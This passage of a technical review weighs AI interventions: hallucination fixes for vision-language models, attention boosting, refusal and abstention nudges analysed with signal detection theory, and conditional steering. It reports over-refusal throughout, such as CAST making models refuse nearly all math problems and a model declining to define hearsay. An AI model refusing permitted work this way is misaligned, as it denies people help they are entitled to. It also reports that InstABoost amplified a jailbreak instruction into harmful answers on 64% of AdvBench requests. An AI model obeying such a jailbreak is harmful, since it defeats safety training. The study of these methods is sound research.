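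SPIN helped only at 128 tokens, where it lowered CHAIRs by 3.8 points. Its captions were also 7% shorter and CHAIRi didn't change, which is roughly what slight truncation would produce. VCD raised CHAIRi at every limit. The controller barely changed CHAIRi, lowering it by 0.6 points at 128 tokens and raising it by 0.3 at 80. The unmodified model's CHAIRi differed by more than that, 1.8 points, between the main test and the 80-token test, although the captions were almost equally long.

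The full method cut CHAIRs by 23% with a 64-token limit and by 58% with a 128-token limit. The study cites this as evidence that truncation doesn't explain all of the gain. However, most of the full method's captions ended before the limit. At 64 tokens, they averaged 27.9 words, compared with 49.5 for the unmodified model. Raising the limit mainly let the unmodified model write more of its least reliable text, so much of the widening gap comes from that model's longer captions.

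Comparing outputs of similar length is fairer, which here means using results from different token limits. With a 128-token limit, the full method produced 43.7 words, fairly close to the unmodified model's 49.5 words with a 64-token limit. The method's CHAIRs was 21.5%, against 28.0% for the unmodified model, and its CHAIRi was 9.2%, against 10.7%. The method still did better, but its lead in CHAIRs was 6.5 points instead of 30, and its CHAIRi was within the unmodified model's confidence interval. The study gives no recall for either setting, so even this comparison doesn't control for informativeness.

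The adapter's 128-token results also need some caution, because its CHAIRs fell from 26.5% at 80 tokens to 22.3% at 128. With greedy decoding, a higher limit can only add text to a caption, so CHAIRs can't fall. If all versions used greedy decoding, as the unmodified model did, the runs must have differed in something besides the limit.

### Learned corrections to attention

A fixed multiplier adjusts attention the same way for every word. *MHSA* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small trained network to adjust the attention on each part of the picture. A second network, the detector, flags a word the model is about to write if the attention pattern is typical of invented objects. The first network then corrects the attention, and the model chooses the word again. The language model's weights don't change.

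The captioning results are for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on two sets of photographs.

| Photographs | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | 37.5% → 21.0% | 16.4% → 9.2% | 86.6% → 83.3% |
| COCO | 21.0% → 18.0% | 5.7% → 5.2% | 56.4% → 55.1% |

On Flickr30k, both error rates fell by 44%, while recall fell by 3.9% of its original value. By the same rough calculation as before, the method removed about half of the invented mentions. For plain truncation to do as well, the text cut from the end of the captions would have to contain half of the invented mentions but only about 4% of the real objects, which seems unlikely. The method would therefore probably still beat truncation on Flickr30k. The gain on COCO is much less certain. If the test used 500 photographs, as is common, a three-point difference in CHAIRs would be little more than one standard error, ignoring the pairing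 of captions.

A matched comparison should also include a harder baseline than truncation. Ding and colleagues already have a detector that flags doubtful objects, so this baseline could block the flagged words and leave the attention unchanged. If it had the same CHAIRi at 83.3% recall, the improvement would come from the detector, and the attention correction would add nothing. A null control could apply random corrections of the same size to the same words.

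The comparison would also need caption lengths and a wider measure of content. Ding and colleagues trained the captioning detector on objects from CHAIR's own list, and the method intervenes only at words that CHAIR covers. Good CHAIR scores are therefore weak evidence about the rest of the caption.

### Is the picture really short of attention?

Methods such as PAI are based on the assumption that models invent objects because they attend too little to the picture. If that were generally true, increasing attention to the picture should help most models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran PAI on three small models with greedy decoding in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. CHAIRs fell from 47.4% to 22.8% on LLaVA-1.5, but it barely changed on DeepSeek-VL-Chat (25.8% to 25.6%) and rose from 39.6% to 41.6% on Qwen-VL-Chat.

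Attention reweighting may contribute little even to the gain on LLaVA. PAI also subtracts the predictions the model makes without the picture, and *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this subtraction produces most of PAI's benefit, while the attention boost alone has a limited effect. It also reports that boosting attention to the whole picture can strengthen the influence of irrelevant regions and introduce new errors.

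Pushing the model's attention strongly towards the picture can also remove correct content. Zhang and colleagues' method adds vectors to the stored data that the model's attention draws on, before the model starts writing. In LLaVA-1.5, changing only the data for the picture cut CHAIRs from 47.4% to 16.8%, but F1 fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. If F1 combines object recall with one minus CHAIRi, recall fell from about 67% to 56%. Changing the text data as well raised F1 to 72.7%, which implies a recall of about 59%. The main results list only CHAIR, so this loss is visible only in the smaller experiment.

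Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*. They point out that the system message and the tokens before it often receive over 70% of a model's attention, although they carry little information. This could leave too little attention for the user's question as well as the picture.

To test this, they removed all attention to the system tokens in the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B and moved it to the picture, the question or both. When it went to both, each gained in proportion to the attention it already had. For example, if the system tokens had 70%, the picture 10% and the question 20%, the picture would end up with 33% and the question with 67%. The table shows results on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions where the right answer is "Yes" 42% of the time.

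| Change to attention | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 89.8% |
| Picture doubled in selected heads | 46.0% | 88.2% |
| System removed, nothing boosted | 45.7% | 89.3% |
| Moved from system to picture | 51.5% | 65.8% |
| Moved from system to question | 58.0% | 39.1% |
| Moved from system to both | 53.3% | 59.6% |

Increasing attention to the question rather than the picture produced the largest gain. The ranking was the same on four other sets of questions. Too little attention to the picture therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for this model's tendency to answer "Yes".

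However, moving the system's attention to both lowered accuracy on MME from 79.0% to 72.8%. MME includes questions about whether a photograph shows a named landmark or scene. "Yes" is right for half of those questions, but the share of "Yes" answers fell from 42.3% to 29.0%, so the model was rejecting more true statements, which is the yes-or-no equivalent of leaving real objects out of a caption.

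On the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, Chan and colleagues found no consistent gains from moving attention to both, and they found gains of no more than 0.5% on Qwen2-VL 7B. They didn't measure coverage in captions. In one informal example, they showed LLaVA a picture of strawberries on a pizza and asked whether the scene was normal. The intervention changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", but the model's explanation called the scene unusual both times. The intervention may therefore change the first word of an answer more than the content that follows.

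### Boosting instructions in text models

In text models, developers can boost attention to the instructions that set the rules for an answer. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. The paper's own method, InstABoost, adds the same constant B to the instruction's attention scores in every head and layer. PASTA reduces attention to everything except the instruction, but only in selected heads. SpotLight varies the boost at each step, aiming to give the instruction a minimum share of attention.

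They also analyse a simplified model in which the instruction supplies m rules and the rest of the text supplies k. With the boost, text that tries to override the instruction needs

(m e^B + k)/(m + k)

times as much influence to succeed. But the useful details in the user's message lose influence by exactly the same factor. With one instruction rule among ten and a multiplier of 20, the factor is 2.9, as in the kitchen example. A boost that protects a safety rule can therefore also make the model neglect the question.

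The experiments below used Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the toxicity test, the model was told to continue a sentence respectfully. The first column of figures gives the share of previously toxic continuations that became non-toxic. A language model scored their fluency from 0 to 2. For *TruthfulQA*, Llama chose between a true and a false answer.

| Method | Toxicity removed | Fluency | *TruthfulQA* accuracy |
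|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5% | 1.48 | 66% |
| Instruction only | 64% | 1.32 | 73% |
| InstABoost | 62% | 1.36 | 73% |
| SpotLight | 58% | 1.10 | 73% |
| PASTA | 58% | 1.33 | 66% |
| Steering vector from a probe | 48% | 1.51 | 68% |

On these two tasks, boosting the instruction did no better than simply including it. Most of the margins of error are nine or ten points, so small benefits could have gone unnoticed. The steering vector removed less toxicity than the instruction did but produced slightly more fluent text.

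Boosting made more difference when the instruction alone often failed or the model refused to follow it. For an instruction to sound sad, InstABoost raised the success rate from 60% to 94%, while fluency fell from 1.82 to 1.48. An instruction to begin with "Sure" and answer even if the response might be harmful never worked by itself on AdvBench requests, but with InstABoost it produced harmful answers to 64% of them. Boosting strengthens whatever instruction it is applied to, so someone who controls the software could use it to defeat a model's safety training as well as to enforce a safety rule.

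The methods also fail in different ways at high strength. When a model was asked to define art, steering it towards sadness with a vector of strength 0.4 gave a readable answer, but a strength of 0.6 produced a loop about "a sense of loss". With SpotLight at a high setting, the model ignored the question and only expressed sadness. With InstABoost, it still answered the question at a multiplier of 19, although its fluency score fell from 2 to 1.

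None of these tests measured how much correct information the answers contained. Guardieiro and colleagues told the relevance judge to ignore completeness and accuracy, and the fluency judge to ignore informativeness. One of their examples suggests that boosting can remove important content. When instructed to sound angry, the model given only the instruction ranted in capitals but still named Japan as the Land of the Rising Sun. With InstABoost, the model was still ranting about the question and had not named a country when the text broke off.

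## Do refusal nudges make a model more discerning or only more reluctant?

Refusal nudges seem mostly to make models more reluctant, although prompts that describe what to look out for may also make them more discerning. Counting refusals of harmful requests can't separate these effects, because the count also rises when a model refuses more requests of every kind.

### Common nudges

The shortest nudges are reminders. Self-Reminder opens the system prompt with "You should be a responsible AI" and repeats the point after the user's message. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested it on 17 models. Goal Priority, a longer prompt reproduced in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), ranks safety above helpfulness but includes an instruction to answer safe requests thoroughly. Some prompts add a fallback rule such as "if unsure, refuse".

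For factual questions, the nudge invites the model to say it doesn't know. The "Refusal Hint" in *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to answer only if it has enough information and is confident, and otherwise to reply "I cannot answer". Other prompts add "Unknown" to a list of options or set out a scoring rule. One in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives one point for a right answer and deducts eight for a wrong one.

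### Separating discernment from reluctance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report one of them. Applied to refusals, the theory assumes that the model assigns each request a level of apparent danger and refuses when that level exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests have a higher level on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap.

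Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(90%) = 1.28. Discriminability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

the distance between the two groups' average impressions. The criterion is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds. The numbers in this table are invented.

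| | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Nudge that only adds reluctance | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Nudge that adds discernment | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

Both nudges raise refusals of harmful requests by ten points. The first does so only by lowering the model's threshold for refusing. The model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests no better than before, so d′ stays at 2.12.

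Both formulas assume that impressions vary equally within the two groups. If they do, plotting z(H) against z(F) at different thresholds gives a line with a slope of 1. For factual answers, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84. With a slope of 0.7, lowering the threshold until the model refused 20% of safe requests would raise H only to 87%. The measured d′ would fall to 1.99 even though the model had become no less discerning, so small changes in d′ are weak evidence of a change in discernment.

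The formulas also let us compare Self-CD and AdaCD, the two contrastive methods that reduce over-refusal. Refusal rates on Llama 3 8B give a d′ of roughly 2.9 with no intervention, 2.2 with Self-CD and 3.3 with AdaCD, so only AdaCD made the model more discerning.

### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote eight families of prompts, each with its own priority:

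- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on sufficient evidence
- following higher-ranking instructions
- ignoring instructions inside quoted text
- giving limited, safe help
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

Each family had three levels of clarity. In the refusal family, one vague prompt was "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts described the requests to refuse, and a third level added a fallback for unclear cases. Each level had three wordings, which made 72 prompts across all families.

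Ten open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters responded to 600 harmful and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The requests came from *XSTest* and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests because of the expense.

The table gives partial eta squared, the share of variation in d′ or c that a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain.

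| Factor | Discriminability (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. The average c was 0.553 for the answering prompts and 0.302 for the refusal prompts, and it was lower for the refusal prompts in all 13 models. At the average d′ of about 2.4, this means that models given refusal prompts refuse 81% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%.

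Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse. The average c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback. The average d′ did not differ significantly across the three (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

However, the average d′ was significantly higher with answering prompts (2.46) than with clarification prompts (2.28) or evidence prompts (2.25). The scoring may explain part of this gap, because it counts responding to a harmful request with a question as a failure to refuse, even if the model recognised the danger. Most other differences in d′ between prompt families were not significant, and their direction varied between models.

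Partial eta squared also exaggerates the difference between the effects on c and d′, because it uses squared differences. Moving c by 0.25 shifts z(H) and z(F) by 0.25 each, while the 0.21 gap in d′ shifts each by only about 0.1, in opposite directions. Measured by these shifts, prompt family affected the criterion two to three times as much as discriminability.

The small samples make the frontier models' scores unreliable. A matched comparison of all 13 models used just eight harmful requests, so refusing one more of them under a given prompt would raise H by 12.5 points. But the main result holds among the ten open models alone, where partial eta squared for prompt family was 0.360 for the criterion and 0.063 for discriminability.

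The study also leaves the strictest nudge, a rule to refuse whenever in doubt, largely untested. Its main text gives "refuse by default" as an example of a fallback, but the fallback prompts in the refusal family tell the model to ask a question when the intent is unclear. Telling it to refuse instead might lower c further.

### Prompts that may improve discernment

Detailed guidance may do more than a statement of priorities. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), models wrote their own safety guidelines, which were then added to the prompt. On one set of harmful requests, the share of Qwen3 8B's responses that were unsafe fell from 93% to 7%, with no increase in over-refusal. Lowering the threshold for refusal alone would normally have increased over-refusal too.

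A prompt can also alert the model to a danger it might miss. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose emerges only from combining information in a long text. Adding a system prompt with an instruction to consider the harm of the combined information substantially improved safety on all three models tested, but its effect on harmless requests varied.

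General safety instructions seem to add little to strong models. In tests of AI agents, *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that these instructions changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point. DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model, gained 5.5 points.

### What a refusal count leaves out

Signal detection theory treats all responses other than refusals the same way, so Gupta and Tanwisuth also sorted about 2.4 million responses into six types and added tests of conflicting instructions from the IHEval benchmark. The last two columns show how common each type was under the prompts meant to encourage it and under all other prompts.

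| Response type | What the model does | Other prompts | Matching prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Answers or carries out the request | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refusal | Declines without a concrete alternative | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Clarification | Asks for information before acting | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Safe help | Withholds unsafe help but offers a safe alternative | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Hierarchy preservation | Openly follows a higher-ranking instruction | 1.3% | 9.1% |
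| Source isolation | Openly treats quoted text as material, not as orders | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A clarifying question may be the best response to an ambiguous request, but it only delays someone whose request was clear. Refusal counts leave out clarifying questions in both cases. Compliance was 5.0 percentage points lower with fallback prompts than with vague ones, but refusals were only 2.9 points higher, so a refusal rate would miss about two-fifths of the drop in compliance. Some of that drop was on harmful requests, where lower compliance is desirable.

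The labels are uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B first sorted the responses using only their text. One human rater labelled 105 responses from the three frontier models and agreed with the final label on 68.6% of them. The labels matched for 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help, which the judge usually called compliance. Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements and found that both the rater and the judge had sometimes misapplied the definitions.

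Safety can also improve while refusals fall. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) inserts safety reminders into a model's reasoning. When the reminders were adapted to each harmful request, the share of responses that a safety classifier rated safe rose from 53% to 68%, while the refusal rate fell from 52% to 46%. Fixed reminders raised the safe share to 90% and the refusal rate to 82%, but the model then tended to avoid harmless questions such as "What kind of drug is crack?"

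A refusal count also misses thinner answers, such as the partial compliance in *Let Them Down Easy!*.

Several studies have checked the quality of ordinary answers under safety prompts or similar defences, but their measures could miss such losses:

- *Safety Game* (2025) selects among answers written under different system prompts. On 50 ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, every method's win rate was between 93% and 97%. With so few instructions, each rate has a standard error of about three points.
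- *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) graded answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. With Self-Reminder, depth had the lowest score on all three models (3.73, 3.56 and 4.61). Depth may also be the weakest quality without the reminder, so these scores alone don't show a loss.
- *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) reports some decline on MMLU under goal prioritisation.

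None of these scores counts the correct facts in an answer, as recall of reference facts would.

### Inviting a model to say "I don't know"

Abstention nudges raise the same problem, because a model that answers fewer questions makes fewer errors even if it skips questions at random. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions, with 99% of its answers correct, and another that answers 80%, with 90% correct. The first answers 0.05% of all questions incorrectly, and the second 8%. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of.

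A risk-coverage curve allows a fair comparison. It plots the error rate among answered questions (risk) against the share of questions answered (coverage). "Answer rate" is a clearer term for the second measure, because "coverage" can also mean the share of relevant facts. The first two columns below come from *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), which withheld a model's answers when its confidence fell below a threshold. The other two columns are calculated from those.

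| Answer rate | Risk | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.7% | 23.6% | 75.4 | 23.3 |
| 63.7% | 9.4% | 57.7 | 6.0 |
| 17.3% | 1.9% | 17.0 | 0.3 |

The first step down removes about as many right answers as wrong ones. Random withholding would remove three right answers for every wrong one, so the threshold separates right from wrong answers fairly well here. The second step removes seven right answers for every wrong one.

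An abstention nudge should at least match a confidence threshold that answers the same share of questions. How well the threshold works depends on how confidence is measured. Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. It averaged 59% when they measured confidence by the model's token probabilities, and 85% when they sampled several answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning.

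Offering "Unknown" as an option can make models far too reluctant to answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added it to true-or-false logic questions for three models. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 79% to 60%. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had skipped. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

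Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered the skipped questions. But guessing would get half of them right, so the models' score of 66% is consistent with knowing only about a third of the answers. The option to skip also reduced the error rate among answered questions from 21% to 9%. The models would have answered about a third of the skipped questions wrongly, compared with a fifth of all questions, so they were somewhat discerning as well as much more reluctant.

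Lei and colleagues tested their Refusal Hint on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer because of missing information or false premises. The hint reduced the share of questions that each of four models attempted from more than 70% to between 49% and 55%, and it improved all four models' scores on a measure that penalises errors by their severity. But Qwen3.7 Plus, for example, correctly answered 68% of the answerable questions with the hint, down from 73% without it.

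Two models given the same hint can differ greatly in how reluctant they are to answer. In the table, the last two rows and the share of answerable questions that the models declined are calculated from the published rates.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| Answerable questions declined | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 75.0% | 61.7% |
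| d′ | 2.25 | 2.15 |
| c | 0.81 | −0.32 |

The models were about equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart. Sol recommended propranolol for a woman with hand tremors although the question gave no diagnosis, while Gemini declined to define hearsay. Reasoning before answering moved the criterion (c) the other way. GPT-5.6 Luna's highest reasoning setting raised c from 0.20 to 0.72 but barely changed its ability to tell the questions apart (d′ rose from 1.99 to 2.08).

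The hint covers two reasons to abstain: the question may have no answer, or the model may not know the answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that a score for whether a question is answerable does little to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model may therefore become better at spotting unanswerable questions but remain just as likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

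Describing the reasons for abstaining may help with the first problem. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote a system prompt that lists situations in which a model should not give a definite answer, such as when an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog without stating its weight. The prompt increased abstention on such questions without significantly reducing precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). In the worked example, the nudge that only increased reluctance would have lowered precision from 89% to 82%, given equal numbers of each kind of request, so this result suggests some gain in discernment. However, Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

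Safety nudges could also affect factual answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations behind the two kinds of refusal in small open models. A classifier trained to recognise requests that call for a safety refusal was 80% to 86% accurate at recognising questions beyond the model's knowledge. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions was only 58% to 63% accurate at recognising the safety requests. This overlap makes it plausible that a safety prompt would also produce more "I don't know" answers.

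### When more reluctance is worth it

A nudge that only adds reluctance can still be the right choice if harmful answers are bad enough. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. Over 100,000 requests, the reluctant nudge in the worked example would prevent 100 harmful answers and cause 9,900 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. That is unlikely for a recipe assistant, but plausible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A benchmark with equal numbers of safe and harmful requests would make the nudge seem worthwhile if a harmful answer were even slightly worse than a needless refusal.

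If p is the share of requests that are harmful, and a harmful answer is k times as costly as a needless refusal, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/(pk)]/d′.

With p = 1%, k = 1,000 and d′ = 2.12, this gives c = −1.09, so the model should refuse 98% of harmful requests and 51% of safe ones. If d′ were 3, a model using the best criterion would refuse 99% of harmful requests but only 23% of safe ones. Better discernment is therefore most valuable when the stakes justify great caution. With clarifying questions and safe help, a cautious model can also give something useful to people with legitimate requests.

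For factual questions, Lei and colleagues set the value of a right answer at 1, the cost of a wrong one at L and the cost of a needless refusal at C. The model should answer when its probability of being right is at least

(L − C)/(1 + L).

The hearsay question was given an error penalty (L) of 4.77, and the penalty for refusing (C) was set at 2, so a model should answer if it is at least 48% sure. Without a penalty for refusing, the threshold would be 83%. When L is below C, as for a question about what two cocktails have in common, the model should always answer.

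The same reasoning can pick a point on a risk-coverage curve. If refusals are free and t is the lowest confidence at which answering is worthwhile, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the value of a policy as

answer rate × (1 − risk − t).

At t = 50%, answering 98.7% of the video questions is about as valuable as answering 63.7%. Of the three settings, answering 63.7% is best at t = 80%, and answering 17.3% is best at t = 90%.

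Developers can't rely on a model to make this calculation itself. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would gain one point for a right answer, lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one, and score zero for abstaining. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. The researchers then counted an answer as an abstention whenever the model's stated confidence fell below the best threshold. This improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. With penalties of ten points or more, GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. That was still worse than never answering, because the model's stated confidence was too high.

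## Does intervening only when needed remove the cost?

Intervening only on risky requests can avoid most of the measured loss of informativeness and helpfulness, if the system rarely mistakes safe requests for risky ones. The remaining loss affects a few people, so averages tend to hide it. Almost all the evidence comes from small open models, and hardly any of it covers how much correct content their answers contain.

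### What a false trigger costs

A conditional intervention has a trigger that decides when to act. For safe requests, the average loss is

f × L,

where f is the false-trigger rate, the share of safe requests that set off the trigger, and L is the share of an answer's useful content that each false trigger removes.

Suppose a model's answers normally cover 60% of the relevant facts. An intervention that removes 2% of the content from every answer lowers coverage to 58.8%, and few people would notice. If the intervention instead triggers on only 2% of safe requests and replaces those answers with refusals, average coverage also falls to 58.8%, but two people in 100 get no answer while the rest lose nothing. The share of answers that lost more than a fifth of their content distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0% in the first and 2% in the second.

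Small tests can miss false triggers. If a trigger fires on 2% of safe requests, a test with 100 safe prompts has a 13% chance of finding no false triggers. False triggers can also cluster by topic, because similar requests produce similar activations. Suppose a trigger fires on every mathematics problem, and 2% of safe requests are mathematics problems. Only 2% of safe requests are then refused overall, but a student who wants help with algebra is refused every time.

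### A threshold on activations

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) compares the model's activations as it processes a request with a "condition vector" learned from harmful and harmless examples. It measures their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. CAST adds a refusal vector only if the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold.

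*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the math problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found the same failure, with CAST lowering GSM8K accuracy from 74.6% to 0.4% for Llama and from 82.9% to 1.1% for Qwen2.5 7B.

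The problem would barely have shown up in an over-refusal test. Llama's compliance with the safe requests in *XSTest* fell by only 2.4 percentage points in the first study and 6.0 in the second, because those requests, unlike algebra, resemble dangerous ones. Both studies compared CAST with their own methods, and the original CAST paper reported that it preserved utility, so other settings might have avoided the failure.

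Kwon and colleagues use a different trigger. It averages, across all layers, the cosine similarity between the activations and a refusal vector, and goes off if the average is positive. On Llama, it caught 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that set it off were harmful. These figures imply that about 39% of the test prompts were harmful and that the trigger went off on about 2.1% of the safe ones.

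Far fewer requests are harmful in ordinary use than in the test. If the share were 1%, 10,000 requests would produce about 77 correct triggers and 211 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the interventions would fall on safe requests. The false-trigger rate might also differ for everyday requests. The proportions in the test match a combination of *XSTest* and the two mathematics benchmarks. If the test used that combination, almost nine-tenths of its safe prompts were mathematics problems.

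### A constraint that protects safe requests

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It calculates a separate push for each activation h:

h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix. To find Δ, Sheng and colleagues recorded activations on about 14,000 safe prompts and identified the directions in which those activations had almost no component. These directions approximate what mathematicians call a null space. They allowed Δ to respond only to these directions, so Δh is close to zero for requests like the safe ones. Within that limit, they used linear regression on 2,000 malicious prompts to make Δh as close as possible to a refusal vector r.

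Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the second was zero for every safe prompt in the sample, as in (3, 0). If malicious prompts gave (3, 2), the regression could learn to push by r times half the second number. The safe prompts would then get no push, and the malicious ones would get the full r. But a safe request unlike those in the sample might give (3, 0.5) and get a quarter of r. The protection therefore depends on how well the sample represents the safe requests people make.

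The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate compares each version's answers with the unmodified model's. The last column averages the results of seven jailbreak attacks.

| Method | *XSTest* compliance | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH | GSM8K | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% | 49% |
| Refusal vector on every request | 4.0% | 10.4% | 37% | 65% | 100% |
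| Surgical | 62.0% | 47.0% | 48% | 80% | 83% |
| CAST | 90.0% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.2% | 48.1% | 46% | 84% | 93% |

AlphaSteer refused most of the attacks and stayed close to the unmodified model on all four utility benchmarks. It may still lose a little utility, since its win rate was below 50% on all three models (48.1% to 48.5%). Each mathematics score comes from only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of four to five points.

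The safe prompts included 900 MATH training problems, which might have given AlphaSteer an unfair advantage over CAST. When Sheng and colleagues removed them, no mathematics score fell by more than four points. Reducing the number of safe prompts from 14,000 to 3,000 had a much larger effect, lowering the average of the four utility scores from 67.3% to 52.9%.

AlphaSteer still trades helpfulness for safety, and the balance depends on what share of directions developers treat as unused by safe prompts. The standard setting is 60%. At 10%, the model refused 82% of attacks and had a win rate of 50.9%. At 90%, it refused 98% of attacks and its win rate was 45.3%. At 99%, the refusal rate rose by one more point and the win rate fell to 34.3%.

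Other methods, including OPIUM and Surgical, alter the vector to reduce over-refusal. Surgical separates the direction behind false refusals from the one behind justified refusals, then applies the altered vector to every request. This may lower L, the loss per intervention, but f stays at 100%. Surgical raised *XSTest* compliance from 82.0% to 87.6% on Gemma 2 9B but greatly reduced it on Llama.

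### Strength scaled to estimated risk

Another option is to push harder when a request seems riskier. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, designed such a method, MoRAS, for models that take images as well as text. The model first writes a short description of the image. The software adds this description and a safety prompt to the request, generates three tokens, and measures how similar the model's predictions are to those at the start of its typical refusals. It converts this similarity S into a risk score between 0 and 1:

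risk = 1/(1 + e^(−a(S − b))).

The software then returns to the original request. For the first three tokens of the answer, it moves the last layer's activations towards those of a typical refusal. The share of the distance they move equals the risk score. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, a is about 16 and b is 0.71, so the activations move less than 1% of the way at a similarity of 0.4, 14% at 0.6, and 90% at 0.85.

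Scaling an intervention's strength can act much like a threshold, because a gradual change in activations doesn't necessarily produce a gradual change in the answer. Suppose the logit of "Sure" is 4 points above that of "Sorry" in the ordinary answer and 6 points below it in a typical refusal. Since the last layer's activations determine the logits almost directly, moving them a fraction r of the way toward the refusal changes the lead of "Sure" to roughly 4 − 10r. With greedy decoding, the model starts with "Sure" if r is below 0.4 and "Sorry" if it is above.

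On LLaVA-1.5 7B, MoRAS cut the rate of harmful answers on one set of requests from 47.2% to 7.6% without changing any of the five utility scores. Adding the description and safety prompt to every request, without the scaled push, was about as safe but lowered the score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, from 30.5 to 28.6.

Results on a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, were less reassuring. Four scores based on short or multiple-choice answers didn't fall, but the MM-Vet score fell from 52.8 to 50.8. Its subscore for written generation fell from 44.9 to 39.0, a relative loss of 13%. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the same subscore fell from 41.1 to 36.9, again with no loss on the short-answer tests. If each false trigger reduced an answer's score to zero, a 13% loss would mean false triggers on roughly one in eight of these questions.

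Park and colleagues describe the overall MM-Vet scores as comparable to the original models'. The benchmark has only 218 questions, and the generation subscore rose slightly on LLaVA-1.5 13B, so chance may explain some of the drops. Even so, a developer who looked only at the short-answer tests would have had no reason to investigate.

### Backtracking when an answer goes wrong

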